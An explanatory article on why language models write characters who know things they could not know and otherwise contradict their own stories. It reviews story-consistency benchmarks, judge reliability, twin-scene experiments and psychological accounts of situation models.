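# Why language models make basic errors about the situation they are describing

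## What is the error, and what must a model keep track of to avoid it?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text by predicting it one piece at a time. The text is usually fluent and mostly sensible, but it occasionally contradicts a basic fact of the situation it describes. For example, a character uses a name she has never heard, or the model advises someone to walk to a car wash to have their car washed. Such errors annoy novelists and game designers, and they have become evidence in a dispute over whether a program that learned to predict text has any representation of the things the text is about.

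A short invented scene contains the error in its simplest form:

> Theo was alone on the platform until a woman came down the stairs. Her name was Mara, and they had never met. When she dropped a glove, he picked it up and held it out. "Thank you, Theo," she said.

The last line is grammatical and polite, but Mara has no way of knowing Theo's name. He never told her, and only the narrator has mentioned it to the reader. In a thriller, the same line could be a hook, with a later chapter explaining why Mara knows who Theo is. It is an error only if nothing in the story explains how she knows.

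### Three records

To keep the slip out, a writer has to hold apart what is true in the story, what the narrator has told the reader, and what each character knows. Suppose that the glove also has a key hidden in its lining, which the author means to reveal in a later chapter. Just before Mara speaks, the records look like this:

| Fact | True in the story | Reader has heard it | Mara knows it | Theo knows it |
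|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man's name is Theo | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The woman's name is Mara | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Theo picked up the glove | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The lining hides a key | yes | not yet | yes | no |

No two columns match, so none can stand in for another. The characters' columns are harder to fill in because writers seldom state what each character knows. Readers have to infer that Mara doesn't know Theo's name from the fact that nobody introduced them. The columns also change as the story moves. If Theo introduces himself while holding out the glove, "Thank you, Theo" becomes correct.

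People who build software for fiction have arrived at much the same division. In *Narrative World Model*, Saifullah, Kornmaier and colleagues (2026) describe a memory system built at the fiction company PocketFM for authors of long serials. The system stores each fact about the story's world with the range of chapters in which it holds. It has a separate field for what the reader knows, and entries for each character's knowledge and "unknowns". It also records the order of events separately from the order in which the narration reveals them. Saifullah and colleagues argue that searching earlier chapters for a relevant passage is no substitute, because the passage may give an object's location from before someone moved it.

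The slip with the name is a recognised example of a wider fault that *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls implausible knowledge, where a character knows something that their location, position or experience gives them no way to know. No published study appears to count how often models make this exact error. The closest cases are in an appendix to *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026). In that study, six models narrated interactive stories based on film plots while a second program, playing a character, tried to get them to make mistakes. Each story had a ledger of established facts, including negative ones, such as that the player does not yet know the villain's identity.

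Three of their cases involve names or acquaintance, and each involves an error in a different record. In the *Halloween* story, Laurie calls out "Michael... Is that you?" before the plot allows her to be aware of him, which is almost exactly Mara's error. In *Toy Story*, the narrator says that nothing reveals the presence of Buzz Lightyear before any toy has heard of Buzz. Here the narrator, rather than a character, uses the name too early. In the *Zombieland* case, the ledger listed two men who had not yet met, but the model wrote them as travelling companions, one of whom had "stammered his name a few miles back". The invented introduction explains the character's knowledge but contradicts the story.

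These are single examples, so they don't establish a rate. All three films are also famous, which weakens them as evidence. A model trained on plot summaries could have gotten "Michael" from them, whereas the name in the platform scene can only have come from the sentences before it.

Conversely, a character may lack knowledge that the story has plainly given them. *Lost in Stories* (2026), which presents a test of consistency in long stories, illustrates one of its error types with a character who claims never to have seen a woman, despite having spent time with her three chapters earlier.

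### Neighbouring errors

When a model contradicts an earlier fact, the error involves only the record of what is true. Kaj Sotala, in the 2025 essay *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, describes co-writing a story with Claude in which a character left her jacket in a closet with an item in its pocket. Later in the scene, Claude had her touch the item in her pocket. Ma and colleagues report a stranger instance from a story based on *Alien*. The ledger placed Dallas on the bridge, but the model put him in a doorway and added "He's not on the bridge" without explaining how he had moved. The old location evidently influenced the sentence but did not prevent the contradiction.

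A model can also ignore a condition that its answer has to meet, even when the prompt states it. Sotala set one story on a planet where the typical inhabitant was hundreds or thousands of years old, then wrote a scene about a character aged between 14 and the early twenties, depending on the version. Claude kept crediting this character with "decades" or "centuries" of experience. In one version, Claude first made this mistake only about a thousand tokens (words or parts of words) after the character's age was mentioned, so forgetting over a long text is an unlikely cause.

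Sometimes people don't state a condition because it is obvious. For example, someone who wants their car washed might ask whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash without saying that the car must get there too. A model that recommends walking has answered as if the question were only about travelling a short distance. Sotala gives a milder case from a story about two federal agents with law-enforcement powers. Claude proposed that they pose as health inspectors to get into a hospital, when they could simply have used their own authority.

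Sotala's examples are one user's anecdotes about models from early 2025 and before. They illustrate the errors but don't show how common they are now. In each example, as in Mara's line, the text follows a pattern that would be right in most situations of that type but is wrong in this one.

### How a model arrives at the word

A model's context is the text it can read at a given moment, which is the prompt plus whatever it has written so far. The model uses the context to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that came next at each point in a huge body of text. In symbols, training lowers the sum of −log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t, where xₜ is the token at position t. Developers then train the model further on instructions and graded answers, but it still writes one token at a time.

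Attention is the part of the network that carries information forward from earlier tokens. At each position, the network scores the earlier positions for relevance and mixes in information from them in proportion to the scores, which allows a name three sentences back to affect the next word. Nothing built into this mechanism marks the first sentence of the scene as narration that Mara cannot hear. All the text arrives in a single stream, so a model has to learn to distinguish the three records.

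The program then picks a token according to the probabilities, a step called sampling, adds it to the context and starts again. In the platform scene, after "Thank you" and a comma, picking a closing quotation mark gives a correct line, but picking "Theo" gives an error. Suppose, for illustration, that the name has a probability of 5 per cent. Any one scene will probably come out right, but in a story with twenty such moments, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, if the moments are independent. Always picking the most likely token would prevent the error wherever the name doesn't rank first, but guarantee it wherever the name does. Once the name is written, it becomes part of the context, so the model predicts the rest of the story from a scene in which Mara has already used it.

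Many current models can also write intermediate text, here called "reasoning", before they answer. A note such as "Mara has not heard his name" would then be in the context and could influence the dialogue. The note can help only if the model writes it and then writes dialogue that agrees with it.

One hypothesis is that "Theo" is a likely token because it appeared recently and belongs to the man Mara is addressing, and the model may have learned to reuse the narrator's name for a character in dialogue. Characters who thank someone by name usually know the name, and it is usually the one the narrator uses. Reusing it therefore predicts much of fiction correctly, and keeping track of who has met whom improves the prediction at only a few tokens in a long book.

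*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) argues that models are used to continuing a scene with everything in view, because fiction often translates foreign speech for the reader and reports what characters failed to notice. The essay *The Bleeding Mind* speculates further that training could teach a model to treat any available information as something the character knows. In its example, a model repeatedly predicts "I don't know" from characters who have no reason to know an answer, and training corrects it each time because the character in the text does answer. Ma and colleagues add that next-token training does not explicitly penalise a logical inconsistency, especially when the sentence containing it is fluent.

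However, competent authors rarely let a stranger use a name she has not heard, so training does penalise a model that favours the name in such scenes. The model can learn the rule as well as the habit only if these scenes are frequent and distinctive enough, which none of these works measured in training text. Experiments can test the hypothesis that the narrator's text supplies the name. If so, changing Theo to Paul in the narration should make Mara say "Paul".

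### What human readers do

*Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2026) summarises a long-standing psychological account of how people keep track of such things. In this account, readers build a situation model, a mental representation of the events that links what the text says with what they already know. They follow causes, time, place, the characters' motives and the protagonist, and revise the model with each new sentence. Because working memory is small, they take in only a little text at a time.

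A sentence can fit the one before it and still contradict something further back. In the standard example, Mary has been a strict vegetarian for ten years, and some sentences later she orders a cheeseburger. The order fits the restaurant scene, but Albrecht and O'Brien found in 1993 that readers detect such contradictions immediately. This suggests that readers can still draw on the wider situation even when the passage at hand reads smoothly. "Thank you, Theo" is the same kind of error, because it makes sense as a reply to someone offering a glove, but the two characters were never introduced.

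People also have trouble setting aside what they know when they reason about someone who knows less, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Susan Birch and Paul Bloom showed in 2007 that it affects adults' judgments of other people's false beliefs. Participants who knew where an object had ended up thought it more likely that a person who had missed the move would look there, provided the place was plausible. Zhang borrows the term for language models, which behave similarly, though the causes may be different. Since people make this error while still having a picture of the situation, a model that attributes its own knowledge to someone else doesn't necessarily lack one.

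### Two senses of "world model"

In AI, a world model is a system's internal representation of entities, their states and the rules for how those states change, which it uses to work out what follows. A situation model is then a world model of one story. Much of the disagreement over whether language models have world models is about how strictly to define the term.

A language model has a situation model of the platform scene in a weak sense if it contains information about the situation. For example, its internal activity might differ depending on whether Mara and Theo have met, or it might answer "no" when asked whether Mara knows the man's name. It has a situation model in a strong sense if that information also governs what it writes, so that it leaves the name out of Mara's dialogue because she has not heard it.

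A model's internal activations can distinguish a coherent story from an incoherent one even when its ratings barely do. De Langis and colleagues gave six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) 25 pairs of stories like Mary's, identical except for a passage that made a later event fit or clash. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell the two versions apart. At the end of the critical sentence, the probe was right about 80 per cent of the time. They also asked the models to rate each story's coherence out of 7. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 gave the coherent stories an average of 6.63 and the incoherent ones 6.61. The largest Llama 3.1 model they tested did far better, with averages of 6.47 and 4.61, so the gap between internal signal and stated judgement varies a good deal from model to model.

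Even the weak reading of the probe result calls for caution, because the probes were much less accurate at separating incoherent events from merely unexpected ones and so may have partly detected surprise rather than contradiction. The models are also old, but Zhang finds a similar split in newer ones without using probes. Most of the open-weight models in those experiments could correctly state what a character was able to hear or understand, but then had the character repeat things the character could not have heard or understood.

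A wrong line from Mara is therefore evidence against the strong sense, at least for that scene, but little evidence about the weak one. A right line is weaker evidence than it seems, because "Thank you," followed by "she said" is a very common pattern that a model could produce without regard to who knows what. A more informative test compares two versions of the scene, one in which Theo has introduced himself and one in which he has not. If information about what Mara knows controls what the model writes, she should be free to use his name in the first version and should never use it in the second.

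## How often do stories written by models contradict themselves?

Paired tests work for a scene like Mara and Theo's, but rewriting every scene of a long story to see what changes is impractical. Studies of longer fiction instead count contradictions, usually with a second language model as the judge. Their results range from about one error per eleven stories to several per story, and the choice of judge accounts for much of the difference.

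### What ConStory-Bench counts

The largest count comes from ConStory-Bench, a test that *Lost in Stories* introduced in March 2026. Its 2,000 prompts call for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, although many systems write far less. Of these prompts, 751 provide only a minimal premise. The rest require the model to continue an opening (432), expand an outline (422) or connect a beginning to an ending (395).

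OpenAI's o4-mini judges the stories. It checks each one for 19 types of error in five categories: timeline and plot, characterisation, world-building, factual detail, and narrative style. It pulls out suspicious passages, compares them in pairs and quotes both halves of any contradiction it reports. In one story, the label on a box of books dates their donation to 1983, but a character remembers her grandmother giving them away in the late 1970s. In another, a man's eyes are described as blue, then as emerald eleven paragraphs later.

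A long story gives a model more chances to make errors, so the benchmark calculates each story's error density, the number of errors per 10,000 words. Two errors in 8,000 words give a density of 2 ÷ 0.8 = 2.5. A model's score is the average density of its stories. Suppose a model writes one story of 8,000 words with two errors, one of 10,000 with three, one of 6,000 with one, and two with no errors, of 8,000 and 800 words. The densities are 2.5, 3, 1.67, 0 and 0, so the score is 1.43. Dividing all six errors by all 32,800 words would give 1.83 per 10,000 words. Most of the difference comes from the 800-word story, which counts as much as any other in the average.

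This matters for the published ranking because some systems wrote very short stories. The last column below uses the two columns before it to pool errors and words.

| System | Published score | Errors per story | Average words | Pooled errors per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 0.113 | 0.09 | 9,050 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 0.37 | 8,929 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 0.09 | 1,241 | 0.73 |
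| DOME (plans and writes in stages) | 1.033 | 0.84 | 8,399 | 1.00 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.447 | 0.38 | 1,442 | 2.64 |
| LongAlign-13B | 3.664 | 0.20 | 1,624 | 1.23 |

GPT-5 has the lowest score, and four systems score above 3. LongAlign-13B's score is 32 times GPT-5's, but it made only about twice as many errors per story. Its score is so much higher partly because nine in ten of its stories were under 1,000 words, and a single error in a 500-word story counts as 20 per 10,000 words. Pooling each system's stories before calculating the rate reduces the gap to about twelvefold. GPT-5 has the lowest rate under either calculation because it wrote some of the longest stories and the judge found an error in about one in eleven of them.

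Contradictions about factual details and timelines are the most common kinds in nearly every system. They account for 0.085 of GPT-5's score of 0.113 and about two-thirds of Claude Sonnet 4.5's score. Most systems also did worse when they had to invent a story from a minimal premise than when the prompt supplied more of the story.

*Lost in Stories* also tested whether errors occur where a model is less certain of the next token. It measured uncertainty as entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th candidate token. Entropy is zero if one token is certain and one bit if two are equally likely. In a small Qwen3 model, it averaged 1.07 bits over whole stories and 1.28 in the passages with errors. In a larger one, it averaged 1.14 and 1.28. These results don't establish the paper's conclusion that a model "does not err unknowingly", because contradictions often involve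 dates, numbers and names, which are probably harder to predict than the surrounding prose even when they are right. A better test would compare entropy at wrong dates with entropy at correct ones.

### How much depends on the judge

*Lost in Stories* tested its judge, o4-mini, on 200 stories that another model had written with 1,000 deliberate errors. o4-mini found 550 of the errors, and 88 per cent of its reports were correct. Two professional web novelists found fewer than one in five. If o4-mini does equally well on accidental errors, GPT-5's true score would be about 0.18 instead of 0.11, which is still very low.

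Newer results make that hard to believe. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, gave 100 of the benchmark's prompts to two later models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. For stories of about 10,000 words written in one go, they reported 8.0 contradictions per 10,000 words from GPT-5.6 Luna and 9.3 from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The first figure is about 70 times the score of GPT-5, an earlier model from the same company. The difference is much more likely to come from the new judge reporting more contradictions than from GPT-5.6 Luna being 70 times worse.

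Part of the gap comes from different ways of counting. According to Wan and Chen, the original benchmark's released code counts how many of the 19 types of error appear in a story, not the number of contradictions. Counted that way, their two models score 5.4 and 6.2.

Scores differ widely even when two papers test the same writing model. In *ConWriter*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed the original protocol and gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash a score of 1.07 on 20 stories averaging about 4,500 words. Wan and Chen's comparable figure is nearly six times as high. Their stories were longer and the prompts differed, but the judge is probably the main cause of the gap. Li and colleagues used so few stories that one extra error in a 3,200-word story would shift a score by about 0.15, so their score of zero for GPT-5.4-nano on the shortest stories doesn't show that newer models have stopped making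 errors.

The newer judge also overcounts. As a control, Wan and Chen inserted 24 pairs of consistent statements into stories, and the judge reported a contradiction of the type it was checking for in a quarter of them. When they inserted real contradictions, it reported each one under an average of about four types. At that rate, a score of 5 or 6 could come from one or two underlying errors per story. This estimate is rough because the inserted contradictions were conspicuous, but it is more plausible than either eight errors per story or one error in every ten stories.

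### Are knowledge errors rare?

Errors like Mara's make up a very small share of these totals. *Lost in Stories* doesn't report them separately, but the whole category that includes them, characterisation, accounts for only 0.005 of GPT-5's score. Wan and Chen count knowledge errors separately and, in the stories written in one go, report 0.09 per 10,000 words for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 0.01 for GPT-5.6 Luna. That is roughly nine errors and one error per hundred stories, or about 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent of all the contradictions reported.

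These figures could be low because the judge is looking for a different kind of error from Mara's. The benchmark's instructions for knowledge errors are mostly about education and historical period, such as a medieval character who uses modern vocabulary. One line covers information that a character could not have accessed, but it adds "given their background", and Mara's error has nothing to do with her background.

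Pairing passages is also a poor way to find such errors, because the story may never state that the character doesn't know the name. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025), a study of how well models detect plot holes, notes more broadly that spotting a contradiction often takes knowledge that the story leaves unstated. Models are also weak at spotting knowledge errors. The best model that Yang and colleagues tested could tell stories with implausible knowledge from sound ones only 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

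Neither ConStory-Bench nor Wan and Chen's version reports how many planted knowledge errors its judge found, so we can't correct the counts for the errors it missed. If Wan and Chen's judge caught one in ten knowledge errors, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's true rate would be 0.9 per 10,000 words, close to the 0.99 they report for contradictions about how long something took. Although the counts don't establish it, knowledge errors may still be rarer than wrong dates and ages, since the characters in a scene usually know each other and have seen the same events.

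### Stories with a player

A judge can catch more of these errors if it has a list of what characters do not know. NCP-Bench, which Ma and colleagues published in August 2026, includes such a list in the ledger of facts for each of its 100 interactive film stories. The ledgers begin with an average of about 17 facts. Each story also has about 12 rules, called commitments. A commitment might require one event to happen before another, a condition to stay true for part of the plot, or the player to reach a goal.

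At each turn, the program playing the character writes up to 50 words, and the narrating model replies in up to 150. Gemini 2.5 Flash then checks the reply against the ledger, the commitments and the player's action. If it finds a conflict and a second check confirms it, the session ends. Otherwise, the program updates the ledger and play continues for up to 100 turns. The benchmark therefore measures how long a story lasts before its first error, while ConStory-Bench measures how many errors a finished story contains.

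Even for GPT-5.2, the best of the six models, only 42 per cent of stories got through 20 turns without a conflict. Its stories averaged 33 turns, against 16 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and fewer than three for Kimi K2.5. Overall, 3.5 per cent of stories reached turn 100 without a conflict. Contradicting an established fact was the most common failure for every model, occurring in 40 per cent of GPT-5.2's stories and 68 per cent of Qwen3-235B's.

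Ma and colleagues reran GPT-4o-mini with a cooperative player to see how much the hostile one had mattered. Sessions lasted 46 turns instead of 22, but 56 per cent still contained a factual conflict, compared with 60 per cent with the hostile player. The hostile player made errors appear sooner but wasn't the main reason for them.

These verdicts look more reliable than the ConStory-Bench counts. When Ma and colleagues used two other judges, the share of GPT-4o-mini's sessions with a factual conflict stayed between 60 and 67 per cent. Human experts who reviewed 100 of the results disputed only four of the factual conflicts. The task is also possible, at least for one film, *Iron Man*. A person narrating it finished the plot without a conflict in 19 turns, and in another session kept going for the full 100. Five of the six models failed on that film within four turns.

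In the *Toy Story* case, the narrator's line that "no sight or sound reveals the presence of Buzz Lightyear" resembles Mara's. In both, a passage that should contain only what one person knows includes a name that person has never heard.

However, the narrator says the line, not a toy. It is also true, and an ordinary third-person narrator could write it, since such a narrator can know more than the character, just as the narrator of the platform scene can use Theo's name. The line breaks the rules here because NCP-Bench's narrator addresses the player as "you" and may reveal only what the player's character could know.

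The model may have picked up the name from the ledger, rather than using it because the film is famous. The ledger is part of the narrator's prompt, and the entry recording that nobody knows of Buzz Lightyear has to name him, even though it is meant to keep the name out of the story. Ma and colleagues don't count this kind of error separately, so their benchmark doesn't give a rate for it either.

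### Length and lost facts

*Lost in Stories* found that the number of errors in a story rose roughly linearly with its length, though the correlation was much stronger for DeepSeek-V3.2 (0.97) than for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.48). This means the error rate per page stays about the same, whereas it should climb if models were steadily losing track of the story.

Wan and Chen measured the rate of contradictions in stories of up to 100,000 words. They first had to change how they measured it, because a judge that reads a very long story doesn't list every contradiction it could. In an early trial, the judge reported 3.7 contradictions in stories of 20,000 words and only 9.3 in stories five times as long. They therefore asked it to use the whole story as evidence but report only contradictions that surfaced in roughly the last 10,000 words.

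For this comparison, the models wrote one chapter at a time from an outline and a running summary, without seeing the earlier chapters. Leaving out abandoned plot threads, which the judge looked for across the whole story, the results per 10,000 words were:

| Length of story | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 words | 8.5 | 5.8 |
| 20,000 words | 10.2 | 7.8 |
| 50,000 words | 10.3 | 7.4 |
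| 100,000 words | 10.6 | 7.4 |

The rate rises between 10,000 and 20,000 words and then barely changes. Some of that rise is expected, because at 10,000 words the judge marks the whole story, including opening chapters that have little before them to contradict.

Wan and Chen could trace how facts got lost in these stories. In a GPT-5.6 Luna story, a Dr Vale says in chapter 13 that she was born in 1961. By chapter 36, the summary has her "born approximately 1963", and in chapter 38 her birth date is 6 February 1963. The summary was over 4,000 words long at that point, so there was room for the right year, but the model had rewritten it after every chapter and the date changed in the process. In another story, a magic stone sings in chapters 2 and 3, but the summary describes the singing as humming. Chapter 8 then describes the stone as singing for the first time since an earlier event, which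 was consistent with all the text the model had when it wrote that chapter.

Something similar can happen in a long conversation. Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a memory system that condenses earlier turns. With it, the model broke far fewer plot commitments, but the share of sessions in which it ignored the player's action rose from 13 to 38 per cent. They suspect that the condensed notes left out details of what the player had done. The share of sessions with a factual conflict hardly changed, at 59 per cent.

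A strong model can find contradictions between distant passages when the original text is still in the context. Wan and Chen planted 120 explicit contradictions in stories, with the conflicting statements up to about 101,000 words apart, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported every one. In an earlier trial, a weaker judge caught 93 per cent in the shorter stories but 53 per cent in those of 50,000 words or more. Finding a conspicuous contradiction on request is easier than avoiding a subtle one while writing, so this result doesn't show that a model writing a story would use a distant fact when it needed to.

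The positions of the errors reported in *Lost in Stories* are also hard to explain by simple forgetting. The paper says that contradictions cluster between 40 and 60 per cent of the way through a story, but the average position is between 34 and 49 per cent for six of the seven types it tabulates, and much earlier for the seventh, confused narrative perspective. If the two conflicting passages fell at random points, the later one would on average be two-thirds of the way through, so contradictions appear earlier than chance would predict. Perhaps models become more consistent as they write, or perhaps the judge checks the first half more thoroughly, as Wan and Chen's trial with longer stories would suggest.

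NCP-Bench offers the clearest evidence that many errors have nothing to do with length. Kimi K2.5 typically failed within three turns, when the story was at most 600 words long and the narrator's prompt still included the current ledger. The steady fall in surviving stories also doesn't show that models forget as a conversation goes on. If GPT-5.2 had run the same risk at every turn, survival of 42 per cent after 20 turns would mean a risk of about 4 per cent per turn and an average session of about 23 turns. The actual average was 33, so the risk appears to have fallen in later turns, though this could be because the easier films lasted longer.

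If a model contradicts a fact because a summary left it out, keeping the original wording should help. It won't help with a scene a few lines long. Yang and colleagues found that models chose actions based on knowledge a character could not have, even in stories that averaged 93 words. The platform scene is shorter still, and when Mara says "Theo", everything the model needs to avoid the error is only a few sentences back.

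## Why do characters speak from knowledge they cannot have?

Changing Theo's name in the narration would show whether Mara's line depends on it. Zhang's October 2026 study applies this kind of paired test to 480 short scenes. The hidden fact in those scenes is an object's location rather than a name, but the error is still that a character repeats information given only to the model.

The scenes imitate games and simulations, in which software records who is present, who can hear whom and which languages each character speaks. The software passes this record to a language model playing one of the characters. The model therefore reads things its character has not heard, along with a note that the character has not heard them.

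### Twin scenes

In one scene, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, plays a volunteer named Mira Sen. The record includes a remark by Alex, "The glove is in the church", marked as inaudible to Mira. When a companion asks her what she found out about the item and its location, the model replied, "I heard Alex mention the glove is in the church". When Zhang separately asked the model whether Mira had heard the remark, it answered no.

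A single reply like this could be a lucky guess, so each scene has a second version that differs only in the hidden fact. In the second version of Mira's scene, Alex says the broom is in the stairwell, and Qwen3.5-9B had Mira report a broom in the stairwell.

Zhang checks whether each reply names the object or place from its own version or from the twin. "Net use" is the percentage of replies that match their own version minus the percentage that match the twin, averaged over both versions. Suppose a model repeats the hidden fact in 60 per cent of its replies and guesses "the church" in the other 40 per cent, whatever Alex said. In the glove version, every reply matches the hidden fact and none matches the twin's, so the difference is 100 percentage points. In the broom version, 60 per cent match and 40 per cent name the twin's church, so the difference is 20. The average is 60, the percentage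 of replies that used the hidden fact, whereas counting matches alone would have given 80. The guesses cancel out because "the church" is right in one version and wrong in the other.

A model could also score zero by having every character claim not to know what was said. To rule this out, Zhang included control scenes in which the character can hear and understand the speech, and measured how often the model reported it.

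### What the models did

In the first experiment, 11 open-weight models of up to 40 billion parameters played characters from a role-playing game. Net use was 67 points for speech in a language the character didn't speak and 72 points for English speech the character couldn't hear. No model scored below 45 in either condition. When Zhang replaced the speech with noise, only 0.3 per cent of replies matched the hidden fact, so the models had been taking that fact from the record.

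Most of the models had read the record correctly. When asked whether the character understood the speech, ten of the 11 gave the right answer in at least 87 per cent of scenes. Net use was still 68 points in the correctly answered scenes. On hearing, Phi-4 and Nemotron-3-Nano answered correctly only 34 and 54 per cent of the time, so some of their errors came from misreading the record. In a few replies, the character admits to not understanding the speech and then says what it was about: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

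A direct question from the companion adds to the problem but is not its only cause. Net use was 82 points when the companion asked what had been said, and about 50 when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it or what they should do next.

A second experiment, with new scenes and invented characters, added actions the character couldn't see and private messages it couldn't read. Net use was 75 points for unheard speech, 36 for foreign speech, 61 for hidden actions and 72 for private messages. The hidden facts also affected what characters did. When four of the models had to choose which of two places to search, moving the hidden object from the second place to the first made them 49 to 63 points more likely to search the first.

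Five of the six proprietary models rarely made the error. In the first experiment's main conditions, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 never exceeded 1 point, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 9. They reported permitted speech about 99 per cent of the time, so they weren't avoiding the error by refusing to answer.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the exception. It scored 26 points when it had to infer from a list of the character's languages that the character couldn't understand the speech and, oddly, 36 when this was explicit in the record. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high reduced the first score from 26 to 3, and the character still reported everything it could understand.

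Reasoning helped the open-weight models much less. They had originally run without it, and when Zhang switched it on in seven of them, net use didn't change for foreign speech and fell by 8.5 points for unheard speech. Nearly all of that fall came from Qwen3.8-27B, which dropped from 73 to 18. GLM-4.7-Flash got worse on foreign speech, where its net use rose from 63 to 89. Size doesn't explain the gap between open-weight and proprietary models either, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger open-weight model, scored 71 and 78.

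These figures are compatible with the low counts of knowledge errors in finished stories. Each of Zhang's scenes contains one conspicuous fact that the character must not use, followed by a question that makes it easy to use. A novel may go many pages without such a situation. The experiment measures how often models fail when the situation occurs, while the story counts also depend on how often it occurs.

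### A change of layout

Net use of unheard speech was 51 points for Gemma-4-31B and 60 for Qwen3.8-27B in the first experiment, but only 4 and 9 in the second. Both experiments had the same rule that the character can't hear the speech, but their prompts had different general instructions, character descriptions and questions, and arranged the scene data differently.

To find out which difference mattered, Zhang took the second experiment's prompts and replaced one feature at a time with its counterpart from the first. Changing only the layout of the scene data took Gemma-4-31B from 0 to 62 points. Layout had much less effect on Qwen3.8-27B, which instead went from 9 to 68 when the character description changed. Zhang then repeated the test on 96 new scenes. The table gives net use, in points, for four of the 11 models:

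| Model | Original prompt | New instructions | New character description | New data layout | New question | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96 | 8 | 100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 | 10 | 72 | 12 | 0 | 71 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 25 | 21 | 78 | 98 | 98 | 100 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 57 | 54 | 74 | 73 | 98 | 90 |

Gemma-4-31B looks perfect in the first column and almost completely unreliable in the fourth. It seems to have learned to withhold information in prompts of a certain form. If it had learned a general rule that characters can't repeat what they haven't heard, rearranging the data should have made little difference. These models have a situation model in the weak sense used earlier, since most can say what the character heard, but whether the dialogue reflects that information depends on details unrelated to the situation.

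The proprietary models were less affected. Changing all four features raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13, while the other four stayed at or below 1. Those four may have learned something closer to a general rule. But the evidence comes from two prompt formats, short scenes and one type of question, and a score of zero in one format may not carry over to another, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's results show.

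### The all-seeing author

Zhang's explanation is that fiction has accustomed models to continuing a scene using all the information in it. If they also do this when playing a character, asking them to write the same line in the role of the scene's author should make little difference. When they wrote as the author, net use was 76 points for foreign speech and 81 for unheard speech, compared with 82 and 87 when they played the character.

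The explanation predicts this result, but the test is weak. Both prompts contain the hidden fact, so any cause that works through the text of the prompt would give similar results for both tasks. The explanation also doesn't account for why models would learn the narrator's wide view from fiction but not the limits that the same books place on dialogue.

Imitation of fiction also doesn't explain the effect of layout. Neither version of the scene data looks like a novel, so it is unclear why only one would prompt a model to write like an all-seeing author. When Zhang described the inaudibility in prose, which is closer to fiction, net use fell by 26 points. The prose may have helped by making the limit clearer, but the drop would still be surprising if resemblance to fiction caused the error.

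Training to be helpful may also contribute. Developers train chat models to answer questions using the information in the prompt, which is usually appropriate. A companion asking what two people said resembles a user asking about a document. This resemblance would explain why a direct question raises net use, but not why the hidden fact still appears so often when the companion asks only what to do next.

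Text in the context can also influence a story when no character's viewpoint is involved. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second model then read two stories and tried to pick the one written with a given secret. For Llama 4, it was right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. One model whose secret was "violin" described a slender stringed instrument with an amber glow. When told to avoid all associations with the word, most models wrote stories so far removed from it that the second model did worse than chance. When the secret was "patience", one story had a man throw a plate at a wall and speed down a highway.

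However, none of the stories contained the secret word, so models can apparently leave out a word when told which one to avoid. Zhang's models named the hidden objects and places outright, and adding a rule that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand lowered net use by only 20 points. One difference is that Holtzman and West told models exactly what to leave out, whereas Zhang's rule required the model to work out which facts it covered and then apply it while writing. On the SimpleToM test, models show a similar gap between stating what a character knows and predicting what the character will do.

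Confirming the all-seeing explanation would require a training experiment. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same stories, with one copy reading versions that describe everything in the scene and the other reading versions limited to what the speaking character perceives. They could then test both copies on Zhang's twin scenes. If the explanation is right, the first copy should make the error much more often. Researchers could also look for evidence inside the models, such as a representation of viewpoint that changes the dialogue when they alter it. Zhang did not examine the models' internal activity.

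### One writer for every speaker

The closest study to that training experiment is two years older. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, compared two ways of simulating a conversation. In "script" mode, one model saw both characters' private information and wrote the whole dialogue. In "agents" mode, two separate models took turns, and each saw only its own character's information. The models were GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B, both long superseded.

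In one task, two strangers at a party each have a list of friends and try to find out whether they have one in common. When one model wrote both strangers' lines, the mutual friend's name first came up, on average, 13 per cent of the way through the conversation, compared with 39 per cent when a separate model played each stranger. The strangers written by one model seemed to guess the right name almost at once because the model had seen both lists. In a bargaining task, buyers and sellers reached a deal 94 per cent of the time when one model wrote both parts, compared with 30 per cent when separate models played them.

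In a third arrangement, Zhou and colleagues let separate models see each other's private information. In the mutual-friend task, these models did about as well as a single scriptwriter, so performance on this task depended on whether the private information was in the context, not on whether one model wrote all the lines. In bargaining, the separate models still did significantly worse than the single scriptwriter, which controlled both sides and could make them agree.

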